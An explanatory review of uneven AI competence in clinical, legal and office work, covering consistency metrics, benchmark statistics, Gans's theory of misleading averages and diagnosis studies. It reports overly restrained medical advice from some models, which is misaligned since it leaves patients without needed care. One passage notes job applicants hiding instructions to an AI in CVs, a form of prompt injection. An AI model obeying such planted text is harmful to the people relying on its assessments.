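# Uneven AI competence in medicine, law, humanities research and administration

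## What uneven competence means and how it is measured

General-purpose AI models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Doctors, lawyers, historians and office staff use the same models to summarize patient records, draft leases, transcribe eighteenth-century letters and fill in expenses forms. The quality of the results varies, often in ways that surprise experts. A model may match an expert at one task and fail at another that the expert finds no harder. Uneven competence, which researchers usually call jaggedness, means large differences in a model's success between tasks that people find about equally hard.

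Uneven competence causes trouble because professionals judge one another by samples of their work. A partner who has seen a junior lawyer analyze a merger agreement well will assume that the same lawyer can calculate a filing deadline. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI systems. If she is right, a few good answers from an AI system are weak evidence that the next one will be good.

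### Origin of the term

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from an experiment with management consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) described a frontier that separates tasks AI does easily from tasks that seem similarly difficult but are beyond its ability. The journal version of March 2026 defines the frontier by AI's effect on workers' results, which improve with AI assistance inside the frontier and get worse outside it. A task can be outside the frontier by the first definition and inside it by the second, since a model may do the task badly alone and still help a careful user.

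On July 25, 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the term "Jagged Intelligence" in a post to describe how the best models of the day could solve complex mathematical problems yet get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Three minutes later, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants' study, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across the phrase there, according to *Phrase*, O'Toole's (2026) note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) added that human intelligence is jagged too, in its own way.

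### Tasks, cases and runs

Writers now use "jaggedness" for several kinds of unevenness. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists unevenness across tasks, model sizes, amounts of reasoning effort and levels of problem complexity. Someone deciding whether to give a model a piece of work needs instead to distinguish unevenness between tasks, between cases of one task, and between repeated runs on one case.

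The consultants' study was about unevenness between tasks. For example, a model might summarize discharge notes well but calculate doses badly, in which case a ward can use it for the notes and leave the doses to staff. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Agents are models that work through a task in several steps with tools such as search or a spreadsheet. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 27.3% of the banking tasks and 12.3% of the consulting tasks.

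A model's competence can vary between cases of the same task. It may sort one patient correctly by urgency and the next one wrongly, though a nurse would find both routine. The cases may differ only in wording. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) took 200 medical exam questions, generated ten rewordings of each, removed those that altered the clinical meaning, and gave the rest to 16 open models. The consistency of the answers depended heavily on the model, and specialised medical training did not reliably improve it. Users cannot prevent this kind of failure by withholding one type of task, such as dosing, because the type of task does not show which cases the model will get wrong.

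A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, because it usually picks its words at random, favouring the likelier ones. Answers often vary even when the user turns this randomness off. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) distilled 500 questions from US appeals in which the judges had split, and put each question 20 times to three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them; the model had weighed the arguments differently. Such variation is partly excusable on questions that divide judges, but less so in an emergency department. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a test of medical triage, a model with web search changed its urgency rating on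 13 of 50 scenarios over ten runs.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task in two benchmarks of general assistance and customer service. They scored consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A model that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in half its runs scores 0. Consistency stayed low across all the models, even though newer ones were more accurate.

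The formula also rightly gives a perfect 1 to a model that fails every time. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), a study of project-management exam questions, found that total scores moved by at most 1.6 percentage points over five runs, and warned that a steady model can still be systematically wrong on particular cases. Steady failure is better for a user than unpredictable failure because it can form a failure pattern, a describable group of tasks on which the model errs more often than it does overall, and which a person can learn to avoid. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argued in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that an organization can more readily deploy a weaker system with systematic failures than a more accurate one whose failures nobody can foresee.

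A pass-or-fail score can hide differences between runs of the same task. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on placing medical orders in a simulated records system, running each task five times with identical inputs. At the more random of two settings, the larger model placed orders on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on every one. Yet on 22 of those tasks, the benchmark recorded a fail all five times. Results from such small models are little guide to how often this happens with leading systems, but the limitation comes from the scoring and would apply to any model.

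### Uneven compared with what?

MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* defines the frontier by AI's shifting strengths and weaknesses relative to human performance. By that standard, a pocket calculator is far more uneven than any chatbot, but this causes little trouble because people know where its abilities stop. Since the comparison is with people, any claim of unevenness depends on a measure of what people find hard, and these measures are rough.

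Time is a common measure of task difficulty. Experts estimated that the average banking task in Vidgen and colleagues' benchmark takes 1.36 hours, the average consulting task 1.69 and the average legal task 2.40. GPT-5's lead in banking may therefore partly reflect shorter tasks. But length can't fully explain the differences between fields, since Google's Gemini 3 Flash did better on the legal tasks (25.9%) than on the shorter consulting tasks (19.3%). The time estimates are also shaky. When other experts carried out 96 of the tasks, they took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimated 1.70.

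Another approach rates each demand a task makes by how many people could meet it. Prunty and colleagues rate demands on memory, reasoning and other abilities separately, using a scale on which most adults would manage level 1 and only a small minority level 5. A model's levels on these abilities form its capability profile. Such a profile lists success or estimated ability by kind of task or by underlying ability, instead of giving one overall score. They compare having this profile to knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres, which predicts the next jump better than knowing that the jumper has cleared 85% of past attempts at unknown heights.

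The most direct measure is a human baseline, the score of professionals given the same tasks under stated conditions. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, calls its physicians' score an "operational baseline" and notes that the physicians might do better under more favorable conditions. A model that exceeds this score has therefore been shown to outperform physicians only under the conditions tested.

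People also perform unevenly from case to case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a long-standing finding in medical education that a physician's performance on one case does not predict performance on the next. In one study of 6,342 medical students, about 80% of the error variance was at the level of the individual item. This is in tension with Mitchell's contrast between people and machines, which probably holds better for broad skills than for individual cases. Both physicians and models handle some cases badly, and the main difference is probably that a colleague would not guess which cases a model will handle badly.

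### Scores and graders

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's 500 legal questions are an example. Mitchell lists the usual weaknesses of benchmarks. The questions may have leaked into the training data. People who write tests for humans, such as bar exams, assume that no test-taker has memorized much of the internet. A model can also be right for the wrong reason, like the image classifier that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant when the photograph contained a ruler.

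Much professional work has no single right answer, so experts write a rubric, a list of criteria for marking it. For advice on a lease, the criteria might include "states the notice period" and "points out that the guarantor has not signed". Rubrics are good at catching errors of omission, where the work leaves out something the case required. A reader easily misses these because nothing on the page looks wrong. An examiner can then average the share of criteria met across tasks or report the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion. The two measures can give different scores. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of Vidgen and colleagues' criteria on the average task, and all of them on 24.0% of tasks.

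A win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer a model's work to a professional's, without knowing which is which. It doesn't require grading criteria. If graders compare 100 pairs of referral letters and prefer the model's in 45, the doctor's in 40, and call 15 a tie, the win rate is 45%. If a report counts ties as wins, the figure becomes 60%.

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so many studies use an automated grader, a model that marks other models' work. How reliable the grader is depends on what it has to judge. Vidgen and colleagues' grader agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 judgments, most of them about whether a specific fact or figure was present. On HealthBench, a large set of health conversations with rubrics, Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians disagreed over whether a response met a criterion in 22.5% of cases, and that an automated grader agreed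 with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This is a respectable result for the grader, but the scores still warrant caution because borderline answers have no settled correct judgment.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model attaches "80% sure" to each of a hundred diagnoses, about eighty should be correct. Alkaeed and colleagues found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy in their medical models, many of which were overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found noticeably better calibration in recent models, but users cannot tell from calibration alone which answers to check. A model that gets 70% of contract questions right and gives 70% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence scores don't help a user find the wrong answers. Telling right answers from wrong ones is a separate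 ability, called discrimination, which had not improved on one of the two benchmarks Rabanser and colleagues used. Without it, users have little protection against overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

### How chance imitates unevenness

Suppose a clinic tries a model on five referral letters and it gets three right. A standard method for estimating the model's true success rate keeps every rate at which a score at least this high and a score at least this low would each occur at least 2.5% of the time. Here the range runs from about 15%, where three or more successes in five occur about that often, to about 95%, where three or fewer do. With 15 right out of 30, the range is still about 31% to 69%.

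Testing a model on only a few examples of each of many kinds of task can make it look uneven by chance alone. If a model has a true success rate of 60% on each of ten kinds of office task and is tested on five examples of each, there is about a 32% chance that it will get a perfect score on at least one kind and 20% or less on at least one other. With 30 examples of each kind, a score of 20% or less would almost never occur.

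Printed error bars are often misleading. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that the usual formula badly understates uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. For three successes out of five, it gives a range of 17% to 103%. For five out of five, it gives a range of zero width, which would mean that the model never errs. A lawyer who checks 20 citations and finds no mistakes can rule out only error rates above about 16%.

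Repeating the test does not fix this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two kinds of noise, one from a model answering the same question differently each time and the other from the particular choice of questions. The total variance is the sum of the two. Running each of the five letters a hundred times reduces only the first kind. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a set of Arabic-language models, reports results from three runs of every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, and the largest swings were mostly on small benchmarks, but these figures measure only the noise between runs.

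### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical work derives what would follow if models had a certain structure. For example, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains why an average score can mislead a user who cannot see where a model is weak. Such an argument can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce the pattern, but not how large the effect is in a real hospital or law firm.

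Most of the numbers come from tests of models working alone. These tests are cheap to run, anyone can repeat them, and they can cover a new model within days, so they are the best source for mapping strengths and weaknesses. But they leave out the professional who would read the output and might or might not correct its errors.

Measuring how AI affects people's work requires randomized experiments, in which chance decides who works with AI, so that a difference in results reflects the tool and not the sort of person who chooses it. These experiments are slow. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, and the journal version of the study came out almost three years later. The choice of tasks also limits what such experiments can show. The researchers built and pretested their "outside the frontier" task so that AI would struggle with it. The experiment can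 therefore establish that AI makes work worse on at least one ordinary-looking task, but not how many such tasks a consultant meets in a year.

Records of use, such as chat logs and court filings, show real work with real consequences. Prunty and colleagues object that these records capture only how people already use today's systems. People also stop giving a model the tasks it does badly, so its worst tasks may drop out of the logs. And a log rarely contains the right answer to compare with the model's.

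In prediction experiments, people or a statistical method forecast where a model will succeed, and researchers compare the forecasts with the model's actual performance. This is the only design that directly tests whether professionals can learn where a model fails. The results may not apply in practice, because participants often get prompt and accurate feedback that offices seldom provide, and what they learn about one model may not hold for its successor.

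## A theory of why average scores mislead users

A benchmark average measures how well an AI model does on the benchmark's tasks, but users bring their own tasks. The economist Joshua Gans built a mathematical theory on this difference in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, first circulated in January 2026. In the theory, users can encounter twice the error that a benchmark shows, even if the benchmark's makers did nothing wrong. This result depends on strong assumptions about which tasks people bring.

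### Gaps between known points

The theory represents every possible task as a point on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's right answer is a number that drifts up and down at random along the line (Brownian motion), so neighbouring tasks tend to have more similar answers than distant ones. The AI has the right answers at some scattered points. For a task between two of these points, it gives the best available guess, which lies on the straight line joining their answers.

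If the gap between the known points has length *X*, and the task lies a distance *d* from one end, the expected squared error of the guess is, in suitable units,

*d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*.

This error is zero at either end of the gap and largest in the middle, where it equals *X*/4. Its average over the gap is *X*/6, so a gap four times as long has four times the average error.

A footbridge on three piers has one span of 2 metres and one of 8, so its average span is 5 metres. But a coin dropped at random onto the bridge lands on the long span 80% of the time, so the average span under a dropped coin is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In Gans's theory, the piers stand for the points the AI knows, and the coins stand for users' tasks.

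The same calculation works for any set of gaps. A task lands in a gap with probability proportional to the gap's length, *X*, so the average gap that users meet is the mean of *X*² divided by the mean of *X*. Since the mean of *X*² equals the variance plus the square of the mean, this is the plain average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. On the footbridge, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so CV is 0.6 and the average gap that users meet is 5 × 1.36 = 6.8.

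The average error in a gap is always a sixth of its length, so the same factor applies to errors as to lengths. Users will encounter an average error 1 + CV² times as large as the one measured by a benchmark that tests every gap equally often. If the known points lie completely at random, the standard deviation of the gap lengths equals their mean, so CV is 1 and the factor is 2. Even spacing would lower the factor to 1, and a few enormous gaps could raise it above 5.

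### When to rely on the AI

Gans sets the value of a perfect answer at 1 and the value of doing without the AI at 0. An AI answer is worth 1 − error/*q*, where *q* is the largest error the user can tolerate before the answer does more harm than good. *q* is high for a newsletter draft and low for a drug dose. A user who sees only the average score, and not the gaps, should rely on the AI only if the average error they will meet is no more than *q*. If known points lie at random, with λ of them per unit of line, the average gap is 1/λ and the condition is *q* ≥ 1/(3λ). A manager who trusts the benchmark would require only *q* ≥ 1/(6λ).

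Suppose the average gap is 6 and *q* is 1.5. The benchmark shows an error of 1, so the manager approves the AI. But the average error on the staff's tasks is 2, so they lose an average of 0.33 on each task they hand over. If they could see the gaps, they would gain from the same AI, because they would hand over only the tasks with an error below 1.5. By Gans's formulas, that is about half the tasks, and the average gain is 0.26 per task, counting the tasks they keep as 0.

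In the theory, a check that reveals how reliable the AI is on the task at hand is better than blind use if it costs less than the losses it avoids, which are 0.60 per task in this example. But the staff could also stop using the AI at no cost, so the check is worth buying only if it costs less than 0.26.

### Why better models can stay uneven

Doubling the number of known points in the example cuts the average gap to 3, the benchmark's error to 0.5 and the users' error to 1. Blind use now gains 0.33 per task. But the users' error is still twice the benchmark's, because the gaps shrank in proportion, which left CV unchanged. Relying on the AI still does more harm than good on about 22% of tasks.

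Where the new points go matters a good deal. Adding a pier in the middle of the footbridge's long span cuts the average span under a dropped coin from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while adding it in the middle of the short span cuts that average only to 6.6. The plain average of the three spans is 3.3 metres either way, so a benchmark that counts every gap once would score both improvements equally. A developer working to raise such a score has no reason to fix the worst gap first.

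Many AI models can also spend extra time reasoning about a hard question. Gans treats this as a second, noisy estimate of the answer, which helps most where the first guess is worst. If the second estimate has an error of 0.5, combining the two reduces the error in the middle of the long span from 2 to 0.4, and in the middle of the short span from 0.5 to 0.25. The larger error is then 1.6 times the smaller one, down from 4 times. This result depends on an assumption about how reasoning works. If reasoning cut every error by the same percentage, the relative unevenness would not change.

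### Learning the map

Users can learn where the gaps are by trying tasks and checking the results. In the theory, the user believes that similar tasks have similar reliability and always tests the task they are least sure about. After *t* tests, the user's uncertainty (measured as a variance) about the least-known task is at most

4*s*²*γ*/(*t* − *t*₀).

Here *s*² is the noise in each check, *γ* is the most information that *t* tests could give about the whole map, and *t*₀ is the number of tests needed to bring the uncertainty everywhere down to the level of the noise. Gans calls this a speed limit on mastery, which is a little misleading, because the formula guarantees that a systematic tester will learn at least this fast but doesn't prove that nobody can learn faster.

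The guarantee gets much weaker as tasks differ in more ways. Under one standard assumption about how rough the map is, halving the guaranteed uncertainty takes about 4 times as many tests if tasks differ in one respect, and about 64 times as many if they differ in five. A clerk who processes one kind of expenses form might therefore learn the map faster than a general practitioner would. Experiments are needed to find out how fast real users learn.

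Even the slow case is optimistic, because it requires people to test the AI where it is likely to be wrong, and a doctor can't do that on patients. People who use an AI only for tasks where they already trust it learn nothing about how it does on others, so they may never find out if the next version gets better at the tasks they avoid. The theory also assumes that a new version is never worse at anything. If that is false, users who rely on what they learned from an old version could trust the new one with tasks it now does badly, as well as avoid tasks the old one did badly.

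### Do tasks arrive evenly?

The doubling of error depends on how benchmarks and users each sample the line, and it requires the benchmark to give every gap equal weight. Gans points to tests that cover many subjects, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57, but each subject probably contains many gaps of different lengths. If the examiners drew their questions evenly from across a subject, long gaps would get questions in proportion to their length, and the bias within that subject would disappear. Nobody knows where the gaps in a real AI model lie, so nobody can say how close a given benchmark comes to equal weighting or to even sampling, and doubling a published error rate would be a mistake.

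Users' tasks also have to arrive evenly along the line, and this is the weaker assumption. If 80% of the coins fall on the footbridge's short span, the average span under a coin is 3.2 metres, less than the plain average of 5, so the benchmark is too pessimistic. Something like this may well happen in professional work. People write a lot about the tasks they do often, and AI models learn from what people write, so common tasks may have the most known points around them. Models score better in common medical specialties, which is consistent with this explanation.

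In the retitled version of the paper, Gans writes that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses the AI for most are the ones it handles worst. This claim is much safer than the factor of 1 + CV², but it is close to arithmetic and doesn't establish whether the benchmark understates or overstates losses in any real workplace.

Experience in medicine suggests that average scores can either overstate or understate how useful a system will be. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* argues that many health AI systems with strong accuracy on past data failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores brought clinical benefits. An uneven mix of tasks could produce this pattern, but so could badly designed software or staff who ignored the output.

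People use AI for some tasks far more than others. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), only 7.6% of the occupational tasks matched to usage data showed any AI use. An existing rating of which tasks AI could feasibly help with was little better than chance at identifying which of the feasible tasks people used it for. But usage records can't settle the direction of the bias, because they show only the tasks people chose to give to AI, and testing the theory requires knowing which tasks their jobs bring them.

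To find out how often an AI would make errors in its work, a hospital or law firm would have to draw a random sample of all its incoming tasks, including those its staff would never give to an AI. It would then run the AI on every task, have professionals mark the results, and compare the error rate for each kind of task with that kind's share of the work. Suppose an AI makes errors in 5% of lease summaries and 25% of deadline calculations. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would show an error rate of 15%. A firm with nine summaries for every deadline calculation would see errors in 7% of its tasks, and a firm with the reverse mix would see errors in 23%.

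Gans recommends that AI providers report performance by category of task, so that buyers can do this calculation themselves. That seems right, and it would cost providers little. It will help only if the categories are narrow, since a single score for "contract work" could hide the same problem within that category.

### Uneven risk

So far the tolerance for error, *q*, has been the same for every task. If *q* varies, an AI that is equally good at every task is still more useful for some than for others. If its error is 1 on every task, its answers are worth 0.9 where *q* is 10 and −1 where *q* is 0.5. Unevenness also matters more when harm grows faster than error. If harm grows with the square of the error, a benchmark that weights randomly spaced gaps equally understates the harm by a factor of 3 instead of 2. A cautious buyer may then do better with an AI that has a worse average but fewer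 very bad gaps.

In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues argue that the risks of using AI can remain uneven across tasks even after its capabilities become more even. Some risks, such as misinformation, come from the AI's own mistakes and should decline as it improves. Others come from people who exploit the AI. A job applicant may hide instructions to it in a CV, or a fraudster may tailor an insurance claim to it. These risks can persist or grow as models become more capable, and they are much greater for some tasks than for others.

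The footbridge example helps show why this is plausible. Ordinary users, like coins dropped at random, meet an average error of 1.13, but an attacker aims for the middle of the longest span, where the error is 2. Improving the average gives little protection against someone who can find the worst point, so the argument is strongest for work in which outsiders supply the documents.

The evidence for this theory is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Chawla and colleagues had six AI models rate 609 tasks from 27 computer occupations. The models scored each task from 0 to 5 on the added risk of using AI and on the reward, meaning the time or money saved after an expert has checked the work. Across occupations, the average reward ranged from 2.70 to 4.13 and the average risk from 1.50 to 4.16. In an extension to 108 healthcare and legal occupations, risk exceeded reward in 99. Lawyers scored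 3.36 for reward and 3.97 for risk, while paralegals scored 3.77 for reward and 3.41 for risk.

A risk of 4 and a reward of 3 are not in the same units, however, so the count of 99 is little help in deciding whether those professions should use AI. Six human experts agreed with 97% of the reward scores and 93% of the risk scores on a sample of 90 computer tasks, but they could see the models' scores and a summary of the models' reasons while judging. The study also has ratings from only one point in time, and the claim is about what happens as models improve. Testing that claim would require counts of actual harm for each task over several generations of models.

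## Tests of models on clinical work

On the prenatal-diagnosis exam in *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, AI models did about as well overall as a mid-career physician. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right. But on questions that described a patient and asked for a judgement, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below a chief physician.

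Newer tests use whole cases, and several draw on the records of real patients. Like the exam, they test models working alone.

### From first suspicion to final diagnosis

A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors draw one up early, when they know little, and then order tests to narrow it down. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They presented each case in stages, with questions on the differential diagnosis, the choice of tests, the final diagnosis and the patient's management, plus some miscellaneous ones. A model that got the differential wrong still received the findings for the next stage. The researchers ran every case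 three times, and medical students marked the answers against the manual's key.

According to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper itself states the failure rate for differentials slightly more cautiously, as "often exceeding 0.80".

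Much of this apparently extreme unevenness comes from how the answers were marked. The questions asked for every option that applied, and an answer counted as a failure if it missed a correct option or included a wrong one. Suppose a question lists eight conditions, and a model or a doctor judges each of them correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. Either one will get all eight right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸), and so will fail 83% of the time.

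Rao and colleagues also measured accuracy, which shows a smaller gap, averaging about 21 points lower for differentials than for final diagnoses. If models got more than 90% of final diagnoses right, their average accuracy on differentials must have been roughly 70% to 80%. That is consistent with a failure rate above 80% only if the accuracy figures include partial credit for lists that were mostly right. Many of the failed lists were therefore probably one or two items off, which is a real fault in a differential but a less serious one than the failure rate suggests.

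The study also did not test physicians. The models did worst on differential diagnoses, even with partial credit, but doctors may do worst on them too, in which case the result is little evidence of uneven competence. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off and disabled web search, so the models had less help than many doctors would give them. This may have lowered the scores, but the cases are public, and some models may have seen the answers in training, which would have raised them.

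### An area in place of an average

Rao and colleagues introduced PrIME-LLM, a single score designed to penalize uneven performance. They draw five axes outward from a point at equal angles, one for each type of question, and mark a model's accuracy along each. Joining the marks makes a five-sided figure. The score is the figure's area divided by the area it would have if every accuracy were 1.

Two neighbouring axes with accuracies *a* and *b* enclose a triangle whose area is proportional to *ab*. The score is therefore

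(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁)/5.

If all five accuracies equal *a*, the PrIME-LLM score is *a*². A model with an accuracy of 0.85 on everything scores 0.72, although its performance is perfectly even. Rao and colleagues reported overall accuracies from 0.81 to 0.90 and PrIME-LLM scores from 0.64 to 0.78. The squares of 0.81 and 0.90 are 0.66 and 0.81, so squaring explains most of the drop. Squaring also widens the gaps between models. The models rank in almost the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.98, although the paper presents the wider gaps as a sign that the new score reveals differences that accuracy obscures.

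Unevenness of the size found in the study barely changes the score. For example, a model might have an accuracy of 0.80 on choosing tests. If its other accuracies differed from that by the average amounts the paper reports, they would be 0.72 for differential diagnoses, 0.93 for final diagnoses, 0.85 for management and 0.88 for the rest. This model would score 0.698, compared with 0.699 for a perfectly even model with the same average accuracy.

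The overall score also depends on the order of the axes, which has no medical basis. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on two types of question and 1 on the other three. Its overall score is 0.65 if the two weak axes are neighbours and 0.60 if a strong axis separates them. A model that scores 0.8 on every type has the same average accuracy and an overall score of 0.64, so the uneven model ranks higher in the first arrangement. A hospital that wants to know where a model is weak would learn more from the five accuracies.

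### Cases in which the model asks the questions

Microsoft researchers found a much larger advantage for AI in a test where the diagnostician has to obtain the information. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. Each opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The diagnostician, either a doctor or an AI system, can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

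A second model, the gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals a finding only on request. When someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the patient, because in early trials the reply "not available" had revealed which lines of inquiry were wrong. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

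Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that has an existing model play five doctors in discussion. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions, another argues against the first of these, and another objects to expensive tests that would add little. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese technology column, retells one of the cases. A patient had suffered months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disorders, ordered several tests and settled on a vague mixture of causes. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, tested the patient's vitamin C and found scurvy.

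The version of the study published in *Science* in October 2026 reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases correctly. Doctors diagnosed 22% correctly without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. These figures come from a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), which also relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the doctors were internists and generalists, whereas hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams.

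### Reconciling the two results

Nori and colleagues did not mark the list of possibilities, only the final diagnosis, which was the strongest stage in Rao and colleagues' study. They also marked it more leniently. A grader scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 as correct, so a diagnosis could miss a detail if treatment would stay largely the same.

The simulation still tests differential diagnosis indirectly, since a diagnostician who never suspects scurvy is unlikely to test for vitamin C. Rao and colleagues' models, by contrast, received the next findings whatever they had suspected. Models could hardly solve four-fifths of the simulation's cases if they were unable to think of the right disease early on, so Microsoft's result is good evidence against this bleakest interpretation of the 80% failure rate.

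The five-doctor panel affected cost more than accuracy. In the 2025 version of the study, OpenAI's o3 solved 78.6% of the cases on its own, and between 79.9% and 85.5% with two versions of the panel. The choice of model made a bigger difference to accuracy, since the older GPT-4o solved only 49.3%. The researchers estimated that visits and tests cost $7,850 per case for o3 alone, $2,963 for the doctors and $2,397 for o3 with the cheaper version of the panel. A hospital that looked only at the accuracy of o3 alone would have missed how many tests the model ordered. This agrees with Rao and colleagues, who found models worse at choosing tests than at naming the final diagnosis.

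The choice of cases matters at least as much. The journal publishes puzzles that a generalist may never meet, and a model trained on most of the medical literature has an advantage on them. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO's score was 1.7 times the doctors', down from 2.3 times on the puzzles. An earlier study of emergency patients, also in *Science*, found a still smaller difference. An OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). That study gave the model only text, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes, while a doctor at the bedside also has to interpret images, sounds and the patient's manner. The three comparisons used different systems and doctors, so the trend is only suggestive, but it is consistent with AI's lead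 being greatest on rare diseases.

### Errors of omission

Most patients need advice on what to do next more than a clever diagnosis. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on such advice, using 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about real patients. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated how much harm could come from taking each action or from failing to take it, so the test can count errors of omission as well as bad advice.

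The five models with the fewest severe errors, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each made 12 to 15 over the 100 cases. The two worst, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, made about 40 each. An imaginary adviser who always reassured the patient and recommended nothing else would have made 29. By that count, some widely used models did worse than this adviser. But the models' errors were concentrated in fewer cases: the worst model made at least one severe error in 22% of cases and the best in about 9%, compared with about 29% for the adviser.

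In the paper's abstract, Wu and colleagues attribute 76.6% of errors to omission. Their detailed results show that this is the share of *severe* errors, and that omissions made up 50.2% of all harmful errors. Part of the 76.6% also comes from the test's design. When they simulated an adviser that picked actions at random, 63.9% of its severe errors were omissions, because severe harm in these cases more often comes from failing to act. The models' own tendency to leave things out accounts for the remaining 13 points or so.

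Telling a model to be careful can make its advice less safe. Wu and colleagues measured restraint, the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate as opposed to debatable. Models with a middling level of restraint gave the safest advice. OpenAI's models tended to be very restrained, and GPT-5 became safer when a prompt pushed it to recommend more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was less restrained, became less safe with the same push. A clinic would therefore have to test the specific model and prompt it intends to use.

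General benchmarks were a poor guide to safety. Wu and colleagues found that safety had a correlation of 0.61 with scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.64 with scores on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. Each correlation leaves about 60% of the variation in safety unexplained. Scores on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, had no significant correlation with safety. No benchmark predicted completeness, the share of cases in which a model recommended everything important. Completeness ranged from 28% to 67% across models.

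Ten board-certified internists answered 30 of the cases between them, using their usual reference sources but not AI. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the internists, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The average model scored 15.6 points higher than the internists on completeness, so doctors evidently leave things out too, at least when judged against what a panel of specialists would have done. The cases were mostly non-urgent questions that had already puzzled a primary care doctor, so the results may not carry over to routine visits or hospital wards.

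### Working in a records system

In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could carry out medical advice, not just give it. They adapted 100 tasks from consultations like those in Wu and colleagues' study and loaded altered copies of real patients' records into a working records system. An agent had to find the relevant results, interpret them, place orders and write a note, which took an average of 27 actions per task.

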